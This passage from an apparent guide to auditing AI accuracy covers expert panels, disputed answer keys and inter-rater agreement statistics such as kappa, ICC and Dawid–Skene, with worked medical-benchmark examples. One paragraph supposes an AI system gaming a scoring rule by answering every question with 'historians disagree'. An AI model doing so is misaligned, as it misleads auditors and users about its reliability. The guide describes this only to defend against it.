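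The rule also depends heavily on the coders, because only a specialist in the period can judge whether an inference is reasonable or whether a gap in the record means that something did not exist. In a 2019 *Nature* paper based on Seshat, Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become large and complex. Critics found that about 60% of the data points on such gods had been missing and that the analysis had treated them as "absent". Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021 but maintained that a corrected analysis supported their conclusion. An AI system makes the same mistake if it states that a society had no such gods when nobody knows. Auditors should therefore include questions to which the right answer is that no evidence survives.

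Historians have since written harder questions. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced HistBench, for which more than 40 contributors wrote 414 questions involving manuscripts, images and 29 languages. GPT-4o with web search got 18.6% right, and a system built for historical research got 27.5% on its first try. Few individual historians could check the whole answer key, because someone who reads medieval Latin charters may know nothing about Chinese inscriptions.

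### Wikipedia, Britannica and who may call something an error

In December 2005 the journal *Nature* compared science articles in Wikipedia with those on *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s website. For *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, the journalist Jim Giles and colleagues sent experts pairs of articles on the same subject without revealing which encyclopaedia each came from. In 42 usable reviews, the experts found four serious errors in each encyclopaedia, such as misunderstandings of important concepts. They also listed 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per article) and 123 in Britannica (about three per article).

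Britannica replied in March 2006 with *Fatally Flawed*, which demanded a retraction. It said that dozens of the supposed errors were not errors and that *Nature* had not checked its reviewers' claims. It also objected to the material the reviewers had received. One reviewer had seen only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, so could hardly judge what the article left out. Some of the text came from Britannica's yearbook or its encyclopaedia for students.

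*Nature* refused to retract, replying that the reviewers had not known which encyclopaedia they were reading, so any mistakes they made should have affected both equally. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison but not of the error counts. Suppose 30% of the alleged errors in each encyclopaedia were not errors. Wikipedia's total would fall from 162 to about 113 and Britannica's from 123 to about 86. Wikipedia would still have about a third more, but Britannica's rate would drop from 2.9 errors per article to 2.0. Someone auditing a claim of 95% accuracy needs the actual rate, so they have to check every alleged error.

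The defence also fails for omissions. A deliberately brief encyclopaedia leaves out more, so a rule that counts omissions penalises it more heavily even if the reviewers are fair. The lawyers in Vals AI's test similarly lost marks for short answers.

*Nature* generally let one outside specialist decide what was an error, while Britannica left the final decision to its own editors and advisers. Someone with no stake in the outcome should have decided after reading Britannica's reply, as with the disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam. An AI company should likewise get to reply before its marks are final.

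### Marking an answer on the range of views

On contested questions, auditors could judge whether an answer fairly describes what scholars think rather than whether it reaches the right conclusion, so they would not have to settle the dispute themselves. A good answer on the New Deal would set out the main positions, attribute them to the right people and indicate how much support each has.

Wikipedia already works roughly this way. Under its neutrality policy, editors should present views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. As a practical test, an editor should be able to find a majority view easily in standard reference works and name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. A view held by an extremely small minority generally does not belong in an article on the wider subject.

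But the range depends on whom the auditors ask. In *Where Is There Consensus Among American Economic Historians?* (1995), Robert Whaples surveyed members of the Economic History Association on disputed propositions, including the claim that New Deal policies as a whole lengthened and deepened the Depression.

| Response | Members in economics departments | Members in history departments |
|---|---|---|
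| Agreed | 27% | 6% |
| Agreed with provisos | 22% | 21% |
| Disagreed | 51% | 74% |

Suppose an AI system answers that experts are about evenly divided. A panel from economics departments would call that fair, while one from history departments would say that it exaggerated a minority view, even though both groups belonged to the same association and specialised in the same subject. For a dispute between countries, such as who was to blame for a war, a panel from only one of the countries would be an even worse guide. Auditors should therefore recruit from each discipline and country with a serious literature on the question and publish who was on the panel. If the groups disagree about the range of expert opinion, auditors should accept an answer that accurately describes the range as either group sees it, or one that explains the split. The survey is also three decades old, so auditors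 would need to ask again.

The evidence behind a view is a better guide to whether it belongs in the range than the number of historians who hold it, which can't settle the question. The legal test of whether a source supports the claim works here too. The British writer David Irving sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt for calling him a Holocaust denier. Richard Evans, a historian of Germany and an expert witness for the defence, traced Irving's claims back to the documents he cited. Irving had presented a note in Heinrich Himmler's telephone log of 30 November 1941 as evidence of a general order not to kill the Jews, but the note concerned a single trainload from Berlin. As with *Robers*, the source was real but did not support the claim. In 2000 the judge found for Lipstadt and ruled that Irving had deliberately misrepresented historical evidence. Auditors can exclude a view on these grounds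 without ruling on any dispute between honest historians, but they need someone who can read the documents.

An AI system could also exploit the rule by answering every question with "historians disagree". Auditors can guard against this by mixing settled questions with contested ones and counting it as an error when the system presents a settled matter as open. The panel should sort the questions and write down the acceptable range of answers for each before anyone sees the system's answers, because members may otherwise be tempted to widen the range for an answer they like. The result measures how fairly a system describes a debate, so auditors should report it separately from the share of factual answers that were correct.

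## Measuring how far auditors agree

Two experts who mark the same answers under the same rules will still disagree about some of them. If they disagree often, a system's accuracy score depends on which expert did the marking. Auditors can measure agreement by having raters mark the same answers independently and calculating how well the marks match. Several common statistics do this, and they can give very different impressions of how well the same marks agree.

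### Percent agreement

The simplest statistic is the share of answers that two raters marked the same way. It is easy to understand, but raters can score well on it without judging the answers. If two people each mark a random 95% of answers correct, they will agree on 90.5% of them on average (0.95² + 0.05²). High agreement is therefore almost guaranteed when a system is as accurate as the drug assistant's maker says.

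*Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of notes from the University of York, describes a 1990 study in which a panel judged whether caesarean sections for fetal distress had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases. Two people who each called 80% of the operations appropriate at random would agree on 68%. Without knowing how many operations the panel called appropriate, readers can't tell whether its members agreed more often than they would have by chance.

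### Cohen's kappa and lopsided marks

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to take account of chance agreement. It suits two raters who sort the same answers into categories such as correct and wrong:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement, and *p_e* is the agreement expected if each rater had assigned marks at random in the same proportions as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

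Suppose two physicians mark the same 200 answers and disagree on 22, with each physician harsher on 11 of those. The table shows two possible distributions of marks for the 178 answers on which they agree.

| | Mostly correct answers | Evenly divided answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both physicians say correct | 170 | 89 |
| Both say wrong | 8 | 89 |
| They disagree | 22 | 22 |
| **Percent agreement** | **89%** | **89%** |
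| Agreement expected by chance | 83% | 50% |
| **Kappa** | **0.36** | **0.78** |

In the first column, each physician marks 181 answers correct, or 90.5%. By chance, they would both say "correct" 81.9% of the time (0.905²) and both say "wrong" 0.9% of the time (0.095²), for a total chance agreement of 82.8%. Kappa is (0.89 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828), or 0.36. In the second column, each physician marks half the answers correct, so chance agreement is only 50% and kappa is 0.78.

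The lower kappa reflects a real difference in how far the physicians agree about which answers are wrong, which is what an accuracy audit is meant to find out. In the first case, each physician marked 19 answers wrong, and the other agreed about only eight of them (42%). In the second, the other agreed about 89% of the answers each physician marked wrong. Some statisticians still regard the lower figure as a flaw in kappa, since the physicians disagreed equally often in both cases.

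The same gap appears in real audits. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians independently marked five AI models' answers to 200 medical questions. On average, pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers, but their mean kappa was 0.61. Agreement was highest, at 89.1%, for Gemma 3 4B, a small model that got only 13.6% of the questions right, and kappa for its answers was 0.62. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, whose answers were more evenly split between right and wrong, agreement was lower, at 82.9%, but kappa was higher, at 0.66.

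Kappa becomes hard to interpret when nearly all the marks are the same. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but a multi-rater kappa was 0.03. On five others they agreed completely, but kappa could not be calculated because chance agreement was also 100%, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. Auditors who expect few errors can avoid this by adding known wrong answers to the set that both raters mark. They should report this, because the resulting kappa will not describe an ordinary sample of answers.

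Critics also object to how kappa defines chance. McHugh's 2012 guide to the statistic points out that it assumes raters guess on every item, which trained raters don't do. One alternative, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), is 2*p_o* − 1 when there are two categories. It is 0.78 for both columns of the table, and it contains no more information than percent agreement. Gwet's *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) proposed AC1, a coefficient that calculates chance agreement differently. AC1 is 0.87 for the first column and 0.78 for the second, so the case in which the physicians could not agree on which answers were wrong scores higher.

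An auditor with the first set of marks could therefore report 0.36, 0.78 or 0.87. Kappa is the most useful of the three for an audit of errors, but auditors should choose the statistic before they see the marks. They should also report how often the raters agreed on the answers that at least one of them marked wrong.

### Weighted kappa for marks on a scale

Many audits use a scale instead of a simple right or wrong. Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 2 and 3 points as no better than one between 0 and 3. Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

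κ_w = 1 − Σ(w × o) / Σ(w × e)

For each possible pair of marks, *w* is the penalty, *o* is how often the pair occurred, and *e* is how often it would occur by chance.

The choice of penalty can change the result greatly. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed the diagnoses of two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans. Each had sorted the same 149 Winnipeg patients into four classes: certain, probable, possible, and doubtful or no multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for only 64 patients, but 64 of their 85 disagreements were by a single step. Ordinary kappa is 0.21. Weighted kappa is 0.38 if the penalty is the number of steps between the two classes, and 0.52 if it is the square of that number. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret if the report doesn't give the weights.

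Weighted kappa often uses squared penalties for disagreement. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) used them in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, where three medical experts scored a chatbot's answers to pregnant women in India on a three-point scale. For correctness, 78% of the experts' scores were within half a point of the average of their colleagues' scores, but the average weighted kappa was only 0.45, and individual pairs ranged from 0.34 to 0.70. Most of the answers were good, and when almost every answer deserves the top mark, experts' scores can easily be close even if they disagree about which answers fall short. The range across pairs also shows that an average kappa can hide a rater who disagrees with the others.

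### Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

With three or more raters, auditors can average the kappa values for every pair, as Philipp and colleagues did, or use *Fleiss' kappa*, which Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971. It is designed for audits in which every answer gets the same number of marks, though not necessarily from the same people. Its formula is the same as Cohen's, but *p_o* is the share of rater pairs who agree on an answer, averaged over all answers, and *p_e* is calculated from all the raters' marks pooled.

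The three pharmacists described earlier each rejected five of 100 answers, and no two rejected the same one. All three agree on 85 answers. On each of the other 15, only one of the three possible pairs agrees. The average agreement between pairs is therefore 0.85 + 0.15/3, or 90%. But 95% of all their marks are "correct", so the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%. Their actual agreement is slightly lower, which makes Fleiss' kappa −0.05.

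Fleiss' kappa doesn't work well when some answers have fewer marks than others. In the maternal health study, all three experts scored only 18 of the 59 answers, two scored 25, and one scored 16. Jha and colleagues therefore compared each pair of experts on the answers they had both scored. *Krippendorff's alpha*, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, can handle missing marks directly:

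α = 1 − D_o / D_e

*D_o* is the observed disagreement and *D_e* is the disagreement expected by chance. Auditors can use alpha with any number of raters, and with categories, scales or measurements, if they choose a suitable measure of the distance between two marks. Alpha is a good default for audits that let experts skip questions outside their competence, as the German study did. In that study, alpha was 0.60 for correctness, close to the average kappa, but only 0.21 for the physicians' ratings of how difficult the questions were.

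Alpha is as sensitive as kappa to lopsided marks, and gives the same 0.36 and 0.78 for the two physicians above. It also can't correct for experts who skip the answers they find hardest to judge. In the German study, the typical physician declined to mark 3% of the answers to the easiest questions and 14% of those to the hardest. Agreement on the answers they marked may therefore be higher than it would have been on all of them.

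### Intraclass correlation for one rater or a panel

For numerical scores, auditors often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. If *A* is the variance due to the answers and *R* is the variance due to the raters, then

ICC for one rater = A / (A + R)

ICC for the average of k raters = A / (A + R/k)

Averaging cancels out some of the raters' individual quirks, so a panel's average is more reliable than a single member's score. Readers can convert the panel's figure to the figure for one rater:

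ICC for one rater = ICC_k / (k − (k − 1) × ICC_k)

In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked five senior practitioners to score reports on 60 patients by 16 AI models and 60 physicians. The practitioners didn't know who or what had written each report. The ICC for the average of their five scores ranged from 0.75 for instructions on how to take the medicine to 0.94 for the Western diagnosis. Xie and colleagues call the scoring highly reliable, but an ICC of 0.75 for the average of five raters corresponds to 0.37 for one (0.748 / (5 − 4 × 0.748)). If a company used this method with only one practitioner, most of the variation in its scores for those instructions would come from the practitioner. It would need to average the scores of about 15 practitioners to reach an ICC of 0.9.

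*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten forms of the ICC. To pick one, auditors have to choose between one rater and an average, and between *consistency* and *absolute agreement*. If one rater always scores a point lower than another, their consistency is perfect but their absolute agreement is not. Consistency is enough for ranking several systems, but auditors need absolute agreement to check a specific claim, such as 95% accuracy, because a harsh rater could make the system fail.

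The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. In Xie and colleagues' study, the ICC for instructions on taking the medicine was 0.75 for all the reports together, but 0.65 for the AI models' reports alone and 0.64 for the physicians'. Several of the models scored more than a point higher than the physicians on this item, so combining the groups widened the spread of scores and raised the ICC without any change in the marking. An audit of one good system is likely to have a lower ICC than a study that compares good systems with bad ones, even if the raters are equally careful.

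### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often describe levels of agreement using labels from Landis and Koch. A kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch wanted consistent terms for discussing agreement between the two neurologists, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". They did not base the divisions on the consequences of disagreement. McHugh's guide mistakenly attributes the labels to Cohen.

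McHugh considers Landis and Koch's labels too generous for health research and proposes stricter ones. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of how clinicians classify blood-flow readings, used both scales. A kappa of 0.61 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but only "moderate" on McHugh's. Krippendorff suggested discounting conclusions based on values below 0.67, which would rule out the German physicians' marks. For the ICC, Koo and Li suggest calling values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and higher values excellent, but they stress that no standard values exist for acceptable reliability.

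Auditors can learn more by working out how far their disagreements could change the result. In the case with mostly correct answers, the system scores 85% if one physician's objection is enough to fail an answer and 96% if both must object. Whether it meets the company's claim of 95% therefore depends on how the 22 disputed answers are counted. Auditors could not learn this from any label for a kappa of 0.36. If the company had claimed only 80%, the same disagreements would not have mattered.

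### Agreeing and being wrong

Even guides to these statistics sometimes confuse agreement with accuracy. McHugh, for example, interprets percent agreement as the percentage of the data that is correct. When two physicians disagree about whether an answer is right, one of them must be mistaken, so 22 disagreements in 200 answers mean that at least 22 of their 400 marks are wrong. Their average accuracy can't be higher than 94.5%, and it could be far lower, because they may both be wrong about answers on which they agree.

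Raters can easily make the same mistake when they have learned the same things or consult the same source, as the pharmacists did with Micromedex. The ten German physicians saw each question beside a reference answer from students' flashcards. They were free to disagree with it, but a mistake in the flashcards could have misled all of them in the same way.

The practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine also agreed closely when they scored the traditional diagnoses, with an ICC of 0.93 for the panel's average. They had trained in the same tradition and used the same written criteria, so their agreement is good evidence that they applied the tradition's concepts consistently. It isn't evidence that the diagnoses identify what is wrong with a patient or that the treatments work. Researchers would have to follow patients' health to find that out.

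Low agreement is more informative than high agreement, because raters who contradict each other can't all be right. But it doesn't show who is mistaken or why, and on some questions experts may have good reasons to differ.

### What an audit report should state

An audit report should name the agreement statistic and its exact form, including the weights for a weighted kappa and, for an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), whether it describes a single rater or the average of several. It should also give the percent agreement and the full table of marks so that readers can calculate other statistics.

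The statistic needs a 95% interval. For Cohen's kappa, the margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n) / (1 − p_e)

where *n* is the number of answers that both raters marked. For the 200 mostly correct answers, this gives an interval of 0.11 to 0.61, which runs from "slight" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. For the evenly divided answers it is 0.69 to 0.87. These intervals allow for the choice of answers but not for the choice of raters. Philipp and colleagues' intervals have the same limitation, so another ten physicians might have agreed more or less than theirs suggest.

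Readers also need to know how many raters marked each answer. All ten German physicians marked the 200 questions used to measure agreement, but the other 3,600 questions in the benchmark had only two raters each, plus a third if they disagreed. The verdicts on those 3,600 questions are therefore less reliable than a majority verdict from ten raters would be.

Finally, the report should give how often the raters agreed before they discussed their marks. If the two physicians meet and settle all 22 disputed answers, their final agreement will be 100%, but that figure doesn't measure how reliably either physician marks alone. A clear report might read: "Two physicians independently marked all 200 answers. Before discussion they agreed on 178 (89%). Both rejected 8 of the 30 answers that at least one of them rejected. Cohen's kappa was 0.36 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.61)."

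## Why medical experts disagree and how a panel reaches a verdict

When two physicians grade the same answer differently, one may have overlooked something, the question may have left out a fact both needed, or they may want different things from a good answer. Agreement statistics can't distinguish between these causes. A panel has to identify the cause, because discussion will usually correct an oversight but will rarely settle a difference in values.

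### How physicians mark answers in HealthBench

OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark in Chinese, reports that HealthBench's rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a good answer should avoid.

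*HealthBench*, a guide from Inspect Evals, a UK government-backed library of AI tests, gives the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. She writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but that she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | 7 |
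| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends consulting her doctor about doses | 4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 |

An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points, which is 22 here. The sample answer in the guide tells the woman that modern insulin pens have very fine needles and that her healthcare team can teach her to inject. A physician who thinks this deals with her fear would give the answer 22 out of 22, while one who thinks a frightened patient needs more would give it 16, or 73%. Disagreement about one criterion can change the score by 27 percentage points.

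Only 33% of HealthBench's criteria concern accuracy. Another 39% concern completeness, and the rest cover areas such as clear communication and asking for missing information. A company would therefore be wrong to advertise its HealthBench score as the share of its answers that are correct.

An AI model does the routine marking, but physicians also marked a large sample of answers themselves. They used 34 criteria that apply to many conversations and that physicians had agreed were important. They recorded only whether an answer met a given criterion.

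### Where the disagreement comes from

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks, given by 186 physicians across 29,511 cases. Each case is one answer judged on one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of all marks were "met", physicians marking at random in the same proportions would have disagreed on about 35% (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so kappa is a little under 0.4.

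*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, distinguishes several kinds of unwanted variation in expert judgment. If one physician accepts 90 of 100 answers and another accepts only 70, they differ in strictness, which is *level noise*. If each accepts 80 but they reject different answers, the difference is *pattern noise*. A physician who would mark the same answer differently next week shows *occasion noise*.

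Level noise is easy to see in the totals. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), one clinician judged 52% of 50 AI answers appropriate, and another judged 70% of the same answers appropriate. An auditor who hired only one of them would have published that clinician's figure without knowing about the other.

HealthBench's marks contain little level noise, which is variation caused by some physicians marking more harshly than others. Borgohain and Mariathas found that which physician gave the mark explained 2.4% of the variation, and which criterion was being marked explained 15.8%. When they removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking habits, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing the harshest markers would have done little to reduce disagreement.

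Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as a mixture of pattern and occasion noise, but their model has no term for the individual answer, so this share also includes real differences between good and bad answers. A rough calculation can separate the noise from these differences. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance of all the marks is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.18. The variance between two physicians marking the same case is, on average, half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11. Disagreement over the same case therefore accounts for a little over 60% of the variation, and at least 20 of the 81.8 percentage points must come from differences between answers that both physicians recognised.

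Nobody marked the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement is occasion noise, though it could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examining breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Auditors can measure this with little extra work by giving each rater a few answers twice, some weeks apart.

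Missing information was one of the few things that clearly increased disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. If a parent asks how much medicine to give a child without mentioning the child's weight, one more question would remove the uncertainty. Asking the patient more questions wouldn't help if the uncertainty came from good trials of a treatment contradicting each other.

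| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing information multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, from 0.15 to 1 in the first row (13.2/86.8) to 0.39 to 1 in the last (28/72). Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, perhaps because of what the criteria covered. Two physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that an answer should admit the evidence is unclear. Disagreement was lowest (19.2%) in the group of cases about whether answers were suitably cautious, and highest (30.0%) in the group about seeking missing information.

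Auditors could reduce disagreement by adding the missing facts to each question, but that would make the test less realistic, because real patients leave things out. It would be better to keep the question incomplete and specify in the rubric how a good answer should handle the gap. Much disagreement would remain either way, because the labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

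Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to use features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion to predict which cases would divide physicians. Their best model had an AUC of 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. Auditors therefore can't save much money by sending a second rater only the answers that look contentious.

Physicians did not agree more often when they marked within their own specialty, but this was a weak test. The data do not include the physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas had an AI model sort the conversations by specialty and assumed that each physician belonged to the specialty they had marked most often. A cardiologist who happened to mark mostly general questions would have counted as a family doctor. Such errors could hide a real effect, so the result does not justify letting physicians mark answers outside their specialty.

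### Three psychiatrists with different ideas of a good answer

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found much more level noise. After training together for 90 minutes, three certified psychiatrists each scored 360 answers by four AI models to invented messages about mental health problems. They rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.09 for boundaries (how clearly the answer explained the limits of an AI) to 0.30 for active listening, and all eight values indicate poor reliability.

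Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most on the most dangerous subjects. A psychiatrist's score differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.60 points on answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 on those that risked supporting self-harm, and 0.46 on those about ADHD. The pattern is real but modest, since the gap between suicide and ADHD is about 0.14 points, and answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations divided the psychiatrists as much as those about suicide.

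The psychiatrists differed most over boundaries. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, C explained that an answer could earn a high mark only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

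The interviews also revealed broader differences. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make people close the chat. C gave the most weight to cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical philosophies, and that neither more training nor more raters would remove the disagreement.

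They are probably right about the philosophies, but a better rubric could have removed much of the disagreement over boundaries. It could have had separate criteria for reminding the user that the adviser is an AI and for suggesting professional help. A and C would probably have agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about how many points the reminder was worth, but they could have argued about that once, before marking began.

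The evidence for C's overall philosophy is also less clear than the evidence on boundaries. Jafari and colleagues say that C saw the most danger in the answers of any psychiatrist, because C gave the highest harm scores. But they also say that 5 is the best score on every scale. If that is correct, C saw the least danger.

### What three raters can show

Three raters are enough to show that qualified psychiatrists can disagree this much, and Jafari and colleagues claim little more than that, calling their results an "existence proof". The sample is too small to show how common each philosophy is. With only one psychiatrist for each, we can't separate the effect of the philosophy from the psychiatrist's own habits. C, for example, might be unusually strict even among psychiatrists who put culture first. The researchers also chose psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical orientations,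 which probably increased the disagreement. Because the interviews came after the marking, the psychiatrists may have given reasons they hadn't thought of while marking.

Overall agreement in the two studies is closer than it first appears. By the calculation above, the two physicians share a little under 40% of the variation in HealthBench's marks. For the psychiatrists, the ICC for all eight qualities together is 0.27. The studies differ mainly in level noise, and much of that difference probably comes from how the marks were collected. A physician deciding whether an answer meets a specific criterion has little room to be generally strict, especially if physicians have already agreed that the criterion matters. A psychiatrist scoring empathy from 1 to 5 must first decide what deserves a 3.

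HealthBench's physicians differ little in general strictness, but this may conceal some differences in philosophy, because a physician who is strict about warnings but lenient about tone can have an average pass rate. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to be stricter on some criteria than on others, these differences accounted for about half of the variation they had attributed to the criteria, or about 8% of the total. That is more than three times the share for general strictness. Auditors who use broad scales therefore need more raters, with a wider range of outlooks, than auditors who use specific criteria.

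### Voting and averaging

The quickest way to reach a verdict is a majority vote. As with the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam, a vote filters out most individual mistakes but can overrule the only person who knows the answer. If only 40% of physicians would notice that a recommended dose is out of date, a majority of a three-physician panel will notice it only 35% of the time.

Voting also needs an odd number of marks. In HealthBench, 94.1% of the cases have exactly two, so most disagreements are ties. Philipp and colleagues, who tested AI models on German clinical questions, had another physician mark each of 2,770 unresolved answers, which settled 2,537 of them (91.6%). A verdict that depends on one deciding vote is weaker than a unanimous one, but readers can't tell the two apart unless the auditors publish the votes.

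Auditors usually average scores that are on a scale. Averaging raises the three psychiatrists' ICC from 0.27 to 0.53, but the result may be a score that nobody on the panel would defend. If A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average of 3 matches neither psychiatrist's standard. The average also depends on who is on the panel. Adding a second psychiatrist like C would lower it to 2.7, although the answer had not changed. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it combines different philosophies into a compromise that nobody chose.

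### Discussion and Delphi rounds

In medical imaging, experts often discuss a case until they all agree. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied how specialists grade diabetic eye disease, a task that involves spotting very small changes in blood vessels. They note that most people in the field expect discussion until everyone agrees to give the best reference standard, but that few researchers had compared it with other methods.

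Discussion works well for images because a specialist can point to a tiny bleed that the others missed, and they can look again. It works less well for the psychiatrists' dispute, because no detail in an answer could prove to A that a reminder about AI was necessary. In such cases the most senior or most stubborn person may prevail, even though the record will show agreement. Jafari and colleagues similarly object to longer training sessions, which they fear would measure conformity to the group. Panels can limit this problem by recording everyone's marks before the discussion and asking members to explain any change in writing.

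The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces open discussion with anonymous rounds. Members send in their marks and reasons privately. An organiser then gives everyone a summary without names, and they mark again, usually for two to four rounds. Rank matters less because members don't know who made which argument. But members may move towards the middle because they dislike being outliers, and the strongest dissenters may drop out. The organiser could mistake either for real agreement. The method is also too slow for thousands of answers, so it is better suited to writing the rubric or settling a few difficult cases.

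A related method from RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, doesn't require consensus. Typically, nine physicians rate how appropriate a treatment is for a certain kind of patient on a scale from 1 to 9, meet to discuss their ratings, and then rate the treatment again. If at least three rate it from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9, the panel records a disagreement and classifies the treatment as uncertain. An audit panel could likewise define in advance what counts as a disagreement.

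### A senior adjudicator

Some projects give the final decision to one experienced person. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, used this method to test AI systems that answer questions about the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two of four oncologists independently answered each of 500 questions from the records. The two answers matched for 326 questions (65.2%). For the rest, a senior haematologist compared both answers and their evidence side by side, and could accept either answer or write a third. These decisions added 143 reference answers. The researchers dropped the remaining 31 questions, mostly because neither oncologist had found enough information to answer.

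The haematologist also classified the disagreements behind those 143 answers:

| Type of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Both answers meant the same thing | 39.2% |
| An error or omission that would not change treatment | 36.4% |
| Different conclusions that would change treatment | 8.4% |
| Ambiguous question or records | 7.0% |
| Only one oncologist gave an answer | 5.6% |
| Both answers correct, but one more detailed | 3.5% |

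Only 12 of the 143 disagreements would have changed a patient's treatment. The best AI system made errors on 12.2% of the questions, and the oncologists disagreed in substance on 13.6%. But 58% of the system's errors were clinically significant, compared with 19% of the oncologists' disagreements. Counting errors and disagreements without classifying them by clinical significance would have made the system look about as reliable as the oncologists.

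A single adjudicator is fast and consistent, but no one else can outvote that person's mistakes. In this study the same haematologist led the writing of the questions, trained the oncologists and later judged the 115 AI answers that differed from the reference answers. The haematologist concluded that the reference answer was wrong in 11 cases and that both answers were defensible in 39. An independent oncologist classified 46 of the 115 again without seeing the first verdicts, and agreement between the two gave a kappa of 0.67. This was a useful check on those verdicts, and auditors could check reference answers in the same way by having a second adjudicator repeat a sample.

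### The Dawid–Skene model

In 1979 the statisticians Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate raters' error rates and the true answers together, without an answer key. One of their examples used anaesthetists' judgments of whether patients were fit for surgery. The calculation usually begins with the majority verdicts. It measures how often each rater disagrees with them, gives more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and produces new verdicts. It then repeats these steps with the new verdicts until the figures stop changing.

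Suppose the model has arrived at these estimates for three physicians:

| | Share of wrong answers rejected | Share of correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Adler | 90% | 2% |
| Dr Brook | 40% | 5% |
| Dr Cruz | 40% | 5% |

Suppose also that 20% of the AI system's answers are wrong. Adler rejects an answer that Brook and Cruz accept. The model compares two probabilities:

The answer is wrong and gets these marks: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.065

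The answer is correct and gets these marks: 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.014

The probability that the answer is wrong is 0.065 / (0.065 + 0.014), or about 82%. A majority vote would have passed it.

The model can identify Adler as the best rater because independent mistakes seldom coincide, so her marks will match each colleague's more closely than Brook's and Cruz's match each other. But if Brook and Cruz trained at the same hospital and share a misconception, their marks will match because they make the same mistakes, and the model will treat Adler as the inaccurate one. Auditors can guard against this by including some answers they already know to be right or wrong.

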